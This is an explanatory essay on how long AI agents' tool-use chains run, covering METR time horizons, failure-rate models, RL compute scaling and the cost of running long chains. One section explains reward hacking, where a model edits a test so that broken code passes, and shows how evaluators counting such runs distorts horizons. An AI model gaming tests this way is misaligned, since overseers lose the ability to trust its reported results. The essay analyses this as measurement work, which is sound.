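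A restart doesn't change the model, so the recovery suggests that something in the accumulated context caused the decline. The cause may have been a lack of things to do after several hours, rather than errors. By default, the agent's only opening instruction is "Begin", and whenever it tries to stop, it gets an automatic message to continue doing whatever it wants. An agent with a well-defined project might stay active for longer.

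*LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests a more conventional kind of work, data analysis in which a user makes a series of requests and the agent's code and variables remain in memory. The average number of steps per request fell by 4.3 between the early and late stages of a task. Part of this drop is due to efficiency, because the agent explores the data early and can reuse the results. But reuse also carries mistakes forward, and most failures involved errors that spread from earlier requests or occurred because the agent lost track of the context or the state of the code.

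The researchers also tried resetting the code environment once during each task. This helped in tasks where the agent had been doing badly and hurt where it had been doing well. Presumably, the reset removed corrupted data in the first case and useful work in the second.

Chance could produce the same pattern. The researchers grouped the tasks by the agent's accuracy in the later part of a run without a reset, then compared it with the accuracy over the same part of a run with a reset. Suppose the agent's true accuracy is 50% on every task and the reset makes no difference. The agent will still score below 30% on some tasks and above 70% on others by chance. In the run with the reset, both groups will average about 50%, so the reset will seem to help on the low-scoring tasks and hurt on the high-scoring ones. Running the tasks again without a reset would show how much of the change is due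 to chance.

### What do benchmarks of long tool use show?

Even benchmarks designed for long tool use can involve fairly short chains. Li and colleagues trained two small models on processed versions of each of three benchmarks. The last two columns of the table give the share of tasks completed with their method.

| Benchmark | Average calls per attempt | Different tools | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
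|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOUCAN | 3.2 | 15,294 | 54.2% | 47.1% |
| TRAJECT-Bench | 6.4 | 715 | 48.3% | 55.7% |
| Toolathlon | 13.5 | 1,250 | 47.8% | 45.1% |

If only the number of calls mattered, success would fall steeply from the first row to the last. Qwen's result on TOUCAN corresponds to a success rate of about 83% per call. At that rate, Qwen would complete only 8% of Toolathlon's tasks, but it completed 48%. One likely reason is that TOUCAN has a much larger collection of tools, which makes each choice harder. A success rate per call therefore can't be carried over from one set of tasks to another.

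These results don't show what frontier models can do. Both models are small, and OpenAI's GPT-4o graded the attempts by reading the record of calls and results. On this benchmark, however, the method made a large difference. Qwen completed 22.7% of the tasks when the researchers only prompted it in the ReAct format, and 32.7% with the best earlier method they tested.

An average success rate also doesn't show how reliably a model solves any particular task. A model could score 47.8% by always solving the same 48% of tasks and never solving the others, or by having a 47.8% chance on every task. With three attempts per task, the first model would succeed all three times on 48% of tasks, and the second on only 11%.

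The two models would need different improvements. The first lacks some ability that the remaining tasks require, so more attempts wouldn't help. The second can do all the tasks but makes random mistakes, so checking and repairing its work could help a lot. With four attempts at each task, it would solve 93% of them at least once. That is useful if a test can identify the successful attempt, as in GLM-5.1's database run, but much less useful if each attempt takes 12 hours and someone has to check the result by hand.

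## How does chain length relate to the length of task a model can complete?

Chain length is only loosely related to task length, because task length is defined by how long a person would need and the number of calls depends on how the model works. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks. It then estimates the task length at which a model's chance of success drops to 50%. This is called the model's time horizon, and forecasters rely on it far more than on counts of calls.

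### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a method with four stages:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, each with a result that a program can score.
2. It pays experienced professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours. For the remaining tasks, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality checks.
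3. It puts the model in a harness, runs it six times on each task and reviews the runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes this curve as

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the human time, $h$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is four hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a one-hour task, 50% on a four-hour task and 20% on a 16-hour task. Its 80% time horizon is therefore one hour. With a flatter curve, where $\beta$ is 0.6, the 50% horizon would still be four hours, but the 80% horizon would fall to 24 minutes.

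A model with a 50% chance of success on tasks of a given length can still succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. When METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### A 30-hour run and a five-hour horizon

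80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in late 2025 Anthropic said Claude had worked on its own for more than 30 hours to build an app similar to Slack. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* notes that in January 2026 the longest time horizon METR had measured for any model was about five hours. These figures are compatible because the first is how long Claude ran in one showcase, while the second is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

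An agent's running time doesn't convert into human time at a fixed rate. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write a program in one attempt and need to look up less. But a slow or confused agent can spend 30 hours on something a person would finish in an afternoon.

The number of calls is no easier to convert into task length. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent parts, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. By the same rule, the 600 company searches described earlier would add almost nothing to a time horizon. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes.

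Chain length and task length should still be related. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps. A model with a longer horizon must therefore be better at keeping a chain on course, but it may not need a longer chain. Suppose a model makes 40 calls per hour of human work and can complete 12-hour tasks in 480 calls. If its successor writes better scripts and makes only 10 calls per hour, it can complete a 36-hour task, three times as long, in 360 calls.

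### How fast have time horizons grown?

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded METR estimates for several important models. The last column shows how quickly the horizon doubled between each model and the one above it.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | Doubling time since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 6.3 months |
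| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 3.7 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 3.0 months |

METR's own trend lines use many more models. METR (2026) introduced its current set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, in January and found that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These rates are about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold growth a year, so a forecast depends heavily on the starting date of the trend it uses.

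In March, METR (2026) reported correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. A 20% reduction equals about a month of progress if horizons double every 89 days. The correction seems to have had little effect on the longer trends. A dashboard by Poleg, based on METR's results file, gives doubling times of 188 days overall and 129 days since 2023.

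However, a tenfold increase in task length, measured in human time, may be harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Most of the progress from GPT-4 to o1 was in this easy range, so the earlier growth may look more impressive than it was. If so, the later speed-up was even larger than the table suggests.

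### Where the measurement runs out

The newest values are the least certain. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't to estimate a horizon, and it has few that are hard enough. METR (2026) noted in its February progress report that most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 longer tasks, but METR timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

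The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 66 hours. The horizon's doubling time since GPT-5 would be about eight months at the lower end and less than six weeks at the upper end. According to Lee, METR's David Rein has stressed that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

Even with harder tasks, the measure would not apply to all work. METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear instructions and need little background knowledge, so METR compares a two-hour horizon with two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. It also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that METR timed a small and biased sample of people, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace human workers. His criticism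 goes too far if applied to the trend, since the same human times are used for every model, but it is a fair warning against assuming that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of any job.

METR has since changed its approach. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five demanding tasks over ten working days and focused on whether the model would speed up AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports METR's next set of results for public models.

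The November update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgement. The human times for the new long tasks are estimates, which remains a weakness.

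### Does every minute carry the same risk of failure?

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, proposed a simple explanation for the decline in success on longer tasks in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). In his model, every minute of human work carries the same risk that the model will fail for good. This is the formula $p^n$ applied to minutes of human time instead of calls, and it gives

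$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is then a half-life, so a task twice as long has a 25% chance of success, and one three times as long has a 12.5% chance. The 80% horizon is $h \times \log_2(1/0.8)$, or about $0.32h$. At 99% reliability, a model with a five-hour 50% horizon could handle only tasks of up to about four minutes.

METR's measurements allow a direct test. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's values for o3 and GPT-5, and values for Claude Opus 4.5 are available from the same original set of tasks.

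| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted by Ord's model | Measured 80% horizon | Measured ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The prediction was too high for all three models, and more than three times too high for Opus 4.5. From o3 to Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon tripled while the 80% horizon rose by only about a third. METR considers the long-run trends at the two levels very similar, so these three models may misrepresent the trend. But for any one model, multiplying the 50% horizon by 0.32 is not a safe way to estimate the 80% horizon.

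One explanation is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose half the tasks have a half-life of 30 minutes and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. Each task follows Ord's model exactly, but the combined success rate falls to 80% at 22 minutes and to 50% at 2 hours 50 minutes, a ratio of 0.13. GPT-5 always solved a third of the tasks of around two hours and never solved another third, which suggests that such differences are large. According to an analysis cited by Zhao, repeated runs of a model on the same task all had the same result 83% of the time across METR's data, compared with about 60% expected for independent runs with no hidden differences between tasks.

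Another possibility is that the risk falls as a task goes on, perhaps because a model that has understood the problem and chosen a good plan has already passed the most dangerous part. Ord came to prefer this view. In 2026, he wrote that "AI agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate / half-life", and that the risk declines during a task. (The hazard rate is the risk of failing at a given moment, provided the attempt hasn't failed already.)

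Zhao shows that a horizon curve can't establish this. The ratio of the two horizons is below 0.25 for all three models in the table. Below that value, the same curve could come from a risk that falls, stays constant or rises within each task, depending on how much the tasks differ.

Repeated runs can help to separate these cases. If the risk of failure is constant within each task, a model is as likely to succeed twice in a row on a one-hour task as once on a two-hour task of the same kind. Its 50% horizon for four successes in a row, meaning the task length at which it manages this half the time, should then be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. But in one analysis that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter.

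Zhao's own estimates for five frontier models on the original tasks also count against a constant or falling risk. On the newer tasks, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao doesn't conclude that the risk rises, because the same pattern would appear if human time were a poor guide to difficulty for AI. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths, and METR's data don't include such tests.

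Measurement problems may also explain part of the gap. METR warns that very high reliability levels are especially sensitive to broken tasks, and the 80% level should be affected too, though less. If a faulty scorer makes a short task impossible to pass, it lowers the success curve at lengths where models should almost always succeed.

### How cheating distorts the result

Reinforcement learning can reward cheating because it reinforces whatever earned a good score. Suppose a model makes eight attempts to repair a program. Seven fail honestly, and the eighth changes the test so the broken program passes. A scorer that checks only the test result gives the eighth attempt a 1 and the others a 0. Under GRPO, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and each honest failure gets −0.38, even if one of them nearly fixed the program. The danger is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the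 model, because it has few honest successes to learn from.

A model that has learned this habit may carry it over to METR's tasks, which are also scored automatically. METR uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several people then review them and correct the scores. Any cheating they miss counts as success. When they do find cheating, they have to decide how to count it, and their choice can greatly change the horizon.

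Suppose a hypothetical model solves 30% of 12-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 30% and fails on 40%. The last column of this table uses the same type of curve as METR, with $\beta$ fixed at 0.8, roughly the value implied by GPT-5's two horizons.

| How the evaluator counts cheating runs | Success rate at 12 hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| As failures | 30% | About 4 hours |
| Leaves them out | 43% | About 8 hours |
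| As successes | 60% | About 20 hours |

Counting runs in which the model cheated as failures may underestimate its ability, since it might have solved some of these tasks if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving them out biases the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do, because the remaining tasks are then easier. Counting them as successes measures the ability to get a passing score by any means. If newer models cheat more often than older ones, the choice also affects the doubling time.

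### Did training on tool use cause the faster growth?

The timing fits reasonably well. Horizons doubled every six months or so between GPT-4 and o1, and in less than four months between o1 and GPT-5, when OpenAI was training its models to use tools through reinforcement learning. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically.

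But several other things changed over the same period. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before it announced its tool-using agents, so if growth sped up with o1, training on tool calls can't be the whole explanation. Greenblatt had also thought an eight-hour horizon was plausible by August 2025 if developers greatly scaled up reinforcement learning. They did, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours 17 minutes, and Greenblatt saw no very large jump. Six months later, Opus 4.6 passed eight hours by METR's central estimate, so the scaled-up training may have just taken longer to lengthen the horizon.

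The fields that sped up are better evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found acceleration on three measures that mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test in which models have no external tools. This is roughly what we would expect if training on tools mattered, though Epoch had only about a year of data from before reasoning models and could easily have missed a change. The acceleration in mathematics also suggests a role for reinforcement learning on checkable problems in general, including long reasoning without tools.

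**Better tools and harnesses.** In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus attributes much of the recent advance to code interpreters, verification and harnesses, not to larger models. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it on a small set of tasks before testing, so newer models may have benefited from better harnesses. In the ReTool experiment, though, a model with a code interpreter and examples of its use did about as well as the text-only model, and pulled ahead only after reinforcement learning. Some harnesses make a large difference on ARC-AGI-3, but Claude Opus 5 performed about equally well in two good harnesses on most of the long tests that Karten and colleagues ran.

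Longer attempts cost more, so some of the growth in task length might come from larger budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run each to speed up the training of a small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so a large budget evidently wasn't enough for the older models. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved speed-ups of about 1% and 1.5%. These gains were still small for that budget, since people needed an estimated $2,500 for each 1%.

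**Better base models and faster research.** Training larger models on more data could also have helped models complete longer tasks, and developers increasingly use AI in their own research. METR spent 11 weeks investigating this at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

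METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours. METR also considered hiring, new data and a research breakthrough, but thought these could not explain why the speed-up had lasted so long. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement. The estimate also covers only one company and can't explain a change that began in 2024. Reinforcement learning could still be a cause, because researchers with AI assistants can build more training environments and test more training methods.

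**Longer reasoning** is the hardest alternative explanation to separate from tool training, because one round of reinforcement learning can teach a model both to think longer and to act better. In the small experiment by Shen and colleagues, allowing the same model extra actions helped more than allowing it extra thought, but the experiment did not compare ways of training the model.

The best direct evidence for tool training comes from experiments like T1, where reinforcement learning after imitation training raised a model's score on command-line tasks by more than 14 points. Together with the pattern Epoch found, this makes it likely that tool training contributed substantially to the faster growth, though nobody can yet say how much. A developer could find out by running versions of one model from before and after tool training on METR's tasks, with the same harness and token budget.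 Testing a third version, trained only on reasoning without tools, would show how much of the gain came from thinking longer.

### What happens in real use?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete its researchers' tasks without human help. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also varied by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

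These figures allow a rough comparison with METR's. If the tasks cluster around the middle of each range and the type of curve METR uses applies, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That is a doubling about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend since 2023. But these horizons are much shorter than METR's, whose central estimate for a model released in February was already 12 hours. Real research tasks are messier than METR's, and people may delegate harder work as their agents improve.

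Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is growing. He points especially to OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly from June to October than forecast. The rough calculation above supports this point. It puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October, though both values are far below the shortest tasks in the data and could be badly wrong. His criticism is therefore stronger for reliable performance and the absolute length of tasks than for the pace of progress at the 50% level.

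Agent time per researcher at OpenAI also rose from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day, the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Researchers can reach that total of nearly 46 hours a day only by running several agents at once, and by mid-October more than two thirds of researchers were running at least four. With four agents, each would average about 11 hours a day. This doesn't measure how long a single run lasts, because an agent could work those hours in one uninterrupted run or in 40 short ones with new instructions in between.

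## Can the computing power behind this training keep growing?

The computing power used for reinforcement learning can keep growing, but probably not as fast as in 2024 and 2025, when it was such a small part of the total that a developer could increase it tenfold at little extra cost. Computing power, or compute, is usually measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a training run performs. Most of it has traditionally gone into pre-training, the first stage, where a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. Once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training, it can grow only as fast as total training compute.

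### A tenfold increase in four months

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1. A chart in the o3 launch video shows its training using ten times as much compute as o1's, but the presenters didn't say what kind of compute it showed. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in May 2025, the chart almost certainly shows reinforcement learning alone. The earliest version of o1 on the chart is plotted at a ten-thousandth of o3's compute and already scores about 25% on the AIME mathematics exam, which would be very unlikely if the chart included pre-training.

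Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* explains that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute adds little to total training compute at first, but soon adds a great deal. The table extends his example, with pre-training compute set to 1 unit.

| Reinforcement learning compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 times |
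| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 times |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 times |

Developers have said little about how they divide compute between reinforcement learning and pre-training. xAI came closest with a chart in its July 2025 launch video for Grok 4, which Ord reads as showing about equal compute for each. The other available figures are Epoch AI's estimates, based on what developers have published about their training.

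| Model | Reinforcement learning compute | Share of pre-training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | Not given | About 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or about $1 million | About 20% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (NVIDIA) | About 10²³ FLOP | Under 1% |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | Under 10²⁰ FLOP | Under 0.01% |

The last two models scored well on benchmarks despite their tiny shares. But the first had already learned by imitating the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and the second by imitating that of OpenAI's o3-mini, so their shares may be a poor guide to the shares of models that advanced the frontier.

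### Did growth slow down in 2026, as Epoch AI forecast?

Epoch AI forecast that if reinforcement learning compute kept growing tenfold every three to five months, it would catch up with the largest training budgets by about 2026. After that, it would grow only as fast as total training compute, around fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might also slow.

DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 170 times less compute than the 10²⁶ FLOP that Epoch AI gives as a minimum for the largest training runs. Because the compute used in the largest runs is also growing, reinforcement learning would take about 8 months to catch up at the faster rate and 15 months at the slower one.

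A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute every four months is a thousandfold increase a year. If each tenfold increase brings the same gain in ability, slowing to fourfold a year would cut the annual gain from this compute by 80%.

No developer seems to have disclosed the share for a 2026 frontier model, so the forecast about compute is still unconfirmed. If Ord reads xAI's chart correctly, xAI had reached the crossover point by mid-2025, somewhat earlier than forecast.

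The possible slowdown in progress is easier to check. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, has risen linearly by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. A large slowdown after the expected crossover should have started to show in data up to September 2026.

Compute may still have had room to grow at some companies, or better methods may have made up for slower growth. Epoch AI had allowed for the second possibility, noting that most of the progress so far might have come from better data and algorithms. We also can't tell from the index how much reinforcement learning contributed. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the index's acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. That estimate could easily be off by a few months, but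 it is still a reason not to credit reinforcement learning with all of the acceleration.

The forecast also left out the many experiments a developer may have to run to find out which tasks and rewards work. These could use far more compute than the final run. Developers could also run short of suitable tasks before they run short of compute.

### How much does each tenfold increase buy?

Ord's estimate comes from two charts that OpenAI published for o1. One shows the AIME score rising with reinforcement learning compute, and the other with the compute used to run the model, which allows longer reasoning. OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, but both appear to cover a hundredfold increase. More compute for running the model raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need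 10,000 times as much compute to raise the score from 20% to 80%.

These numbers fit a rule in which each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute doubles the odds of a correct answer (successes per failure), and each tenfold increase in the compute used to run the model quadruples them.

| Increase in compute | Score if spent on reinforcement learning | Score if spent on running the model |
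|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 10 times | 33% | 50% |
| 100 times | 50% | 80% |
| 1,000 times | 67% | 94% |
| 10,000 times | 80% | 98% |

The chart for o3 provides a rough check of the rule. The score rose from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning compute, compared with the 85% the rule predicts.

Ord goes much further, concluding that reinforcement learning can't deliver even one more improvement as large as the jump from one GPT generation to the next. Each of those jumps used about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier research suggests that getting the same improvement by running a model for longer would take 1,000 times more compute, and Ord estimates that reinforcement learning would need the square of that, a million times more. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips, so a millionfold increase from there would mean replacing every chip with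 five data centres of 200,000 chips each.

This result depends heavily on the slope he read from the charts. If reinforcement learning needed 1.5 times as many factors of ten instead of twice as many, the answer would be about 30,000 rather than a million. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) advises caution even about the 10,000-fold figure, because that figure rests on a few data points and charts without numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to use compute efficiently while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total cost.

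Better algorithms can steepen the slope. Epoch AI cites an experiment in *The Art of Scaling RL Compute for LLMs* (2025) where an improved method had more than twice the slope of GRPO on comparable benchmarks. If the same improvement applied to OpenAI's models, the 10,000-fold increase would shrink to less than a hundredfold. However, the experiment used much less compute than o1 or o3, and OpenAI may already have been using something better than GRPO.

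### Straight lines and ceilings

A straight line on these charts can't continue forever, because a score can't exceed 100%. Ord assumes that OpenAI's lines are the middle of an S-shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling RL Compute for LLMs* fits its results with a curve that levels off, which can be written as

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R(C)$ is the score after spending compute $C$, $R_0$ is the score at the start, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the score rises.

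For example, a hypothetical model might start at 20% and have a ceiling of 70%, with $B$ equal to 1. If it gets halfway from its starting score to its ceiling in 1,000 chip-hours, it will have reached 45%. Its score will be 65% after 10,000 hours and 69.5% after 100,000. The last tenfold increase adds less than five points, and no amount of compute will get the model to 75%.

It therefore matters whether a better method raises $B$ or $A$. With a higher $B$, the model approaches the same ceiling with less compute, but it doesn't end up better. A higher $A$ makes higher scores possible, but it can be hard to detect in a short run because a method with a lower ceiling may be ahead at that point.

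OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 cover mathematics without long chains of tool calls, so they may be a poor guide to this kind of training. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) cites an encouraging theoretical result from 2023, in which Hilton and colleagues found that a longer task changes the coefficient of the scaling relationship but not its exponent. If a task ten times longer needs five times as much compute to reach one level of performance, it will also need five times as much to reach the next. Longer tasks would then need more compute at every level, but they wouldn't hit diminishing returns any sooner. However, that work predates reasoning models, and nobody seems to have tested the result on chains of hundreds of calls.

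The 2026 studies of tool use don't settle whether the computing power behind this training can keep growing. Wu and colleagues varied rewards, tasks and model size, but they did not publish a curve of success against compute, and they write that a practical recipe for scaling this training "remains elusive". Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* that a lot of the compute is wasted, because many tasks produce no learning signal and the updates take a lot of compute. Their two remedies made training substantially faster without making the model worse. Efficiency gains like these have the same effect as adding compute, but a developer can make each one only once.

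Liu and colleagues also found that scores on tool-calling tests can change substantially with the random seed, the system prompt or how the harness carries earlier reasoning forward. A scaling curve for tool use would therefore need repeated runs in one fixed harness. Otherwise, a change in the test setup could be mistaken for an effect of compute.

### One bit for a whole attempt

Another reason to expect slow progress is that a pass-or-fail score contains very little information. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, the score of one attempt carries on average

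$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

bits. At a 50% success rate this is exactly 1 bit, at 25% it is 0.81, and at 1% only 0.08, because a failure is no surprise when almost every attempt fails. A group of eight attempts with a 25% success rate therefore provides at most about 6.5 bits, whether each attempt took five calls or 5,000.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) attributes the standard version of this argument to Ord and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In Ord's version, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), pre-training provides up to 16 bits of information per token at first and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text.

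| Kind of training | Tokens per score | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, later stages | 1 | About 3 |
| Reinforcement learning on long reasoning | Over 10,000 | Under 0.0001 |
| Reinforcement learning on long agent tasks | About 1 million | Under 0.000001 |

The last row is a guess based on METR's tests, in which o3 could use up to 16 million tokens per task, including the text it read. Ord concludes that reinforcement learning on such tasks provides roughly a millionth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training, and that this ratio will fall further as tasks get longer. He cites the technology writer Steve Newman, who notes that a model would learn very slowly if it had to finish a month of work to gain a single bit.

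Long attempts also use more computing power, so the same amount allows fewer of them. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during reinforcement learning. That is enough for 200 million attempts of 10,000 tokens but only 2 million attempts of a million tokens. With eight attempts per task, 2 million attempts would cover the 85,267 tasks DeepSeek used for V3.2 about three times.

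Adding more chips doesn't shorten a single attempt. The ReTool experiment used 400 updates. If each update had to wait for new attempts that took 12 hours, that many updates would take 200 days. Asynchronous training avoids this wait, but the model then learns from attempts by older versions of itself.

### Do the missing bits matter?

Partial credit is the obvious way to get more information from each attempt. A rubric with five items has six possible scores, so it can provide up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a pass/fail score. Rating each of 80 steps on a four-point scale raises the limit to 160 bits. But a judge model assigns these scores, so the information is only as good as its judgement. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a more detailed final score. In the FALCA experiment, segment and step rewards added 3.5 points, which is a useful gain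 but far smaller than the increase in information.

Developers could also use each attempt more than once, which wouldn't add information but might help the model learn more from what it already has. Older reinforcement learning systems, such as those that learned to play Atari games, stored past attempts and learned from them repeatedly. According to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*, this works poorly for language models because their training is very sensitive to attempts from an outdated version of the model. Zhao and colleagues saw this problem with one of their two models but not clearly with the other, so some reuse may be possible.

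The third reply is that the bits from reinforcement learning are more useful. Most of what a model learns in pre-training has nothing to do with completing a particular task, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board (Ord's own example). A score for success or failure is always relevant to the task. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* adds that fine-tuning a model on its own successful attempts provides information on every token, yet works less well than reinforcement learning. If only the number of bits mattered, this fine-tuning should work far better.

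The essay, which is explicitly speculative, also claims that ten updates can be enough for strong gains. This is less efficient than it sounds, because each update can draw on hundreds of long attempts. Still, the scores from those attempts contain very little information. Phi-4-reasoning's reinforcement learning consisted of 90 updates with 64 problems each and eight attempts per problem, or 46,080 attempts in total. Pass-or-fail scores for all of them would contain less than 6 kilobytes of information.

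A few kilobytes can be enough only if the model can already nearly do the task. Both sides of this debate accept that reinforcement learning depends on a strong base model. Developers therefore add mid-training, a stage in which the model learns from large amounts of text resembling the target tasks, to raise its success rate enough for reinforcement learning to work. Because of this dependence, more compute for reinforcement learning may achieve little without more compute for the earlier stages.

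The information argument is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a model improves at the tasks developers train it on. It may be a better guide to how broadly its abilities improve. Ord's best guess is that reinforcement learning can make a model extremely good at the chosen tasks but will produce fewer unplanned abilities than pre-training did.

### What does it cost to run a long chain?

A long chain of tool calls is expensive mainly because the model has to process its earlier context at every step. Suppose a model makes 4,000 calls, averaging 100,000 tokens of input and 300 tokens of output per call. It the end, it processes 400 million input tokens but writes only 1.2 million output tokens. At invented prices of $1 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the chain costs $412, of which $400 is for input.

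Providers reduce this cost by storing the results of earlier computations. If each call adds a 2,000-token result and the stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, the same chain costs about $59. Context management can reduce these savings, because removing something from the middle of the context usually means the provider must process everything after it again.

Costs vary greatly between tasks. In the search experiments by Yen and colleagues, the designs tested with two open-weight models cost between 3 and 16 cents per question. In METR's experiment on speeding up the training of a language model, a single run could cost up to $10,000.

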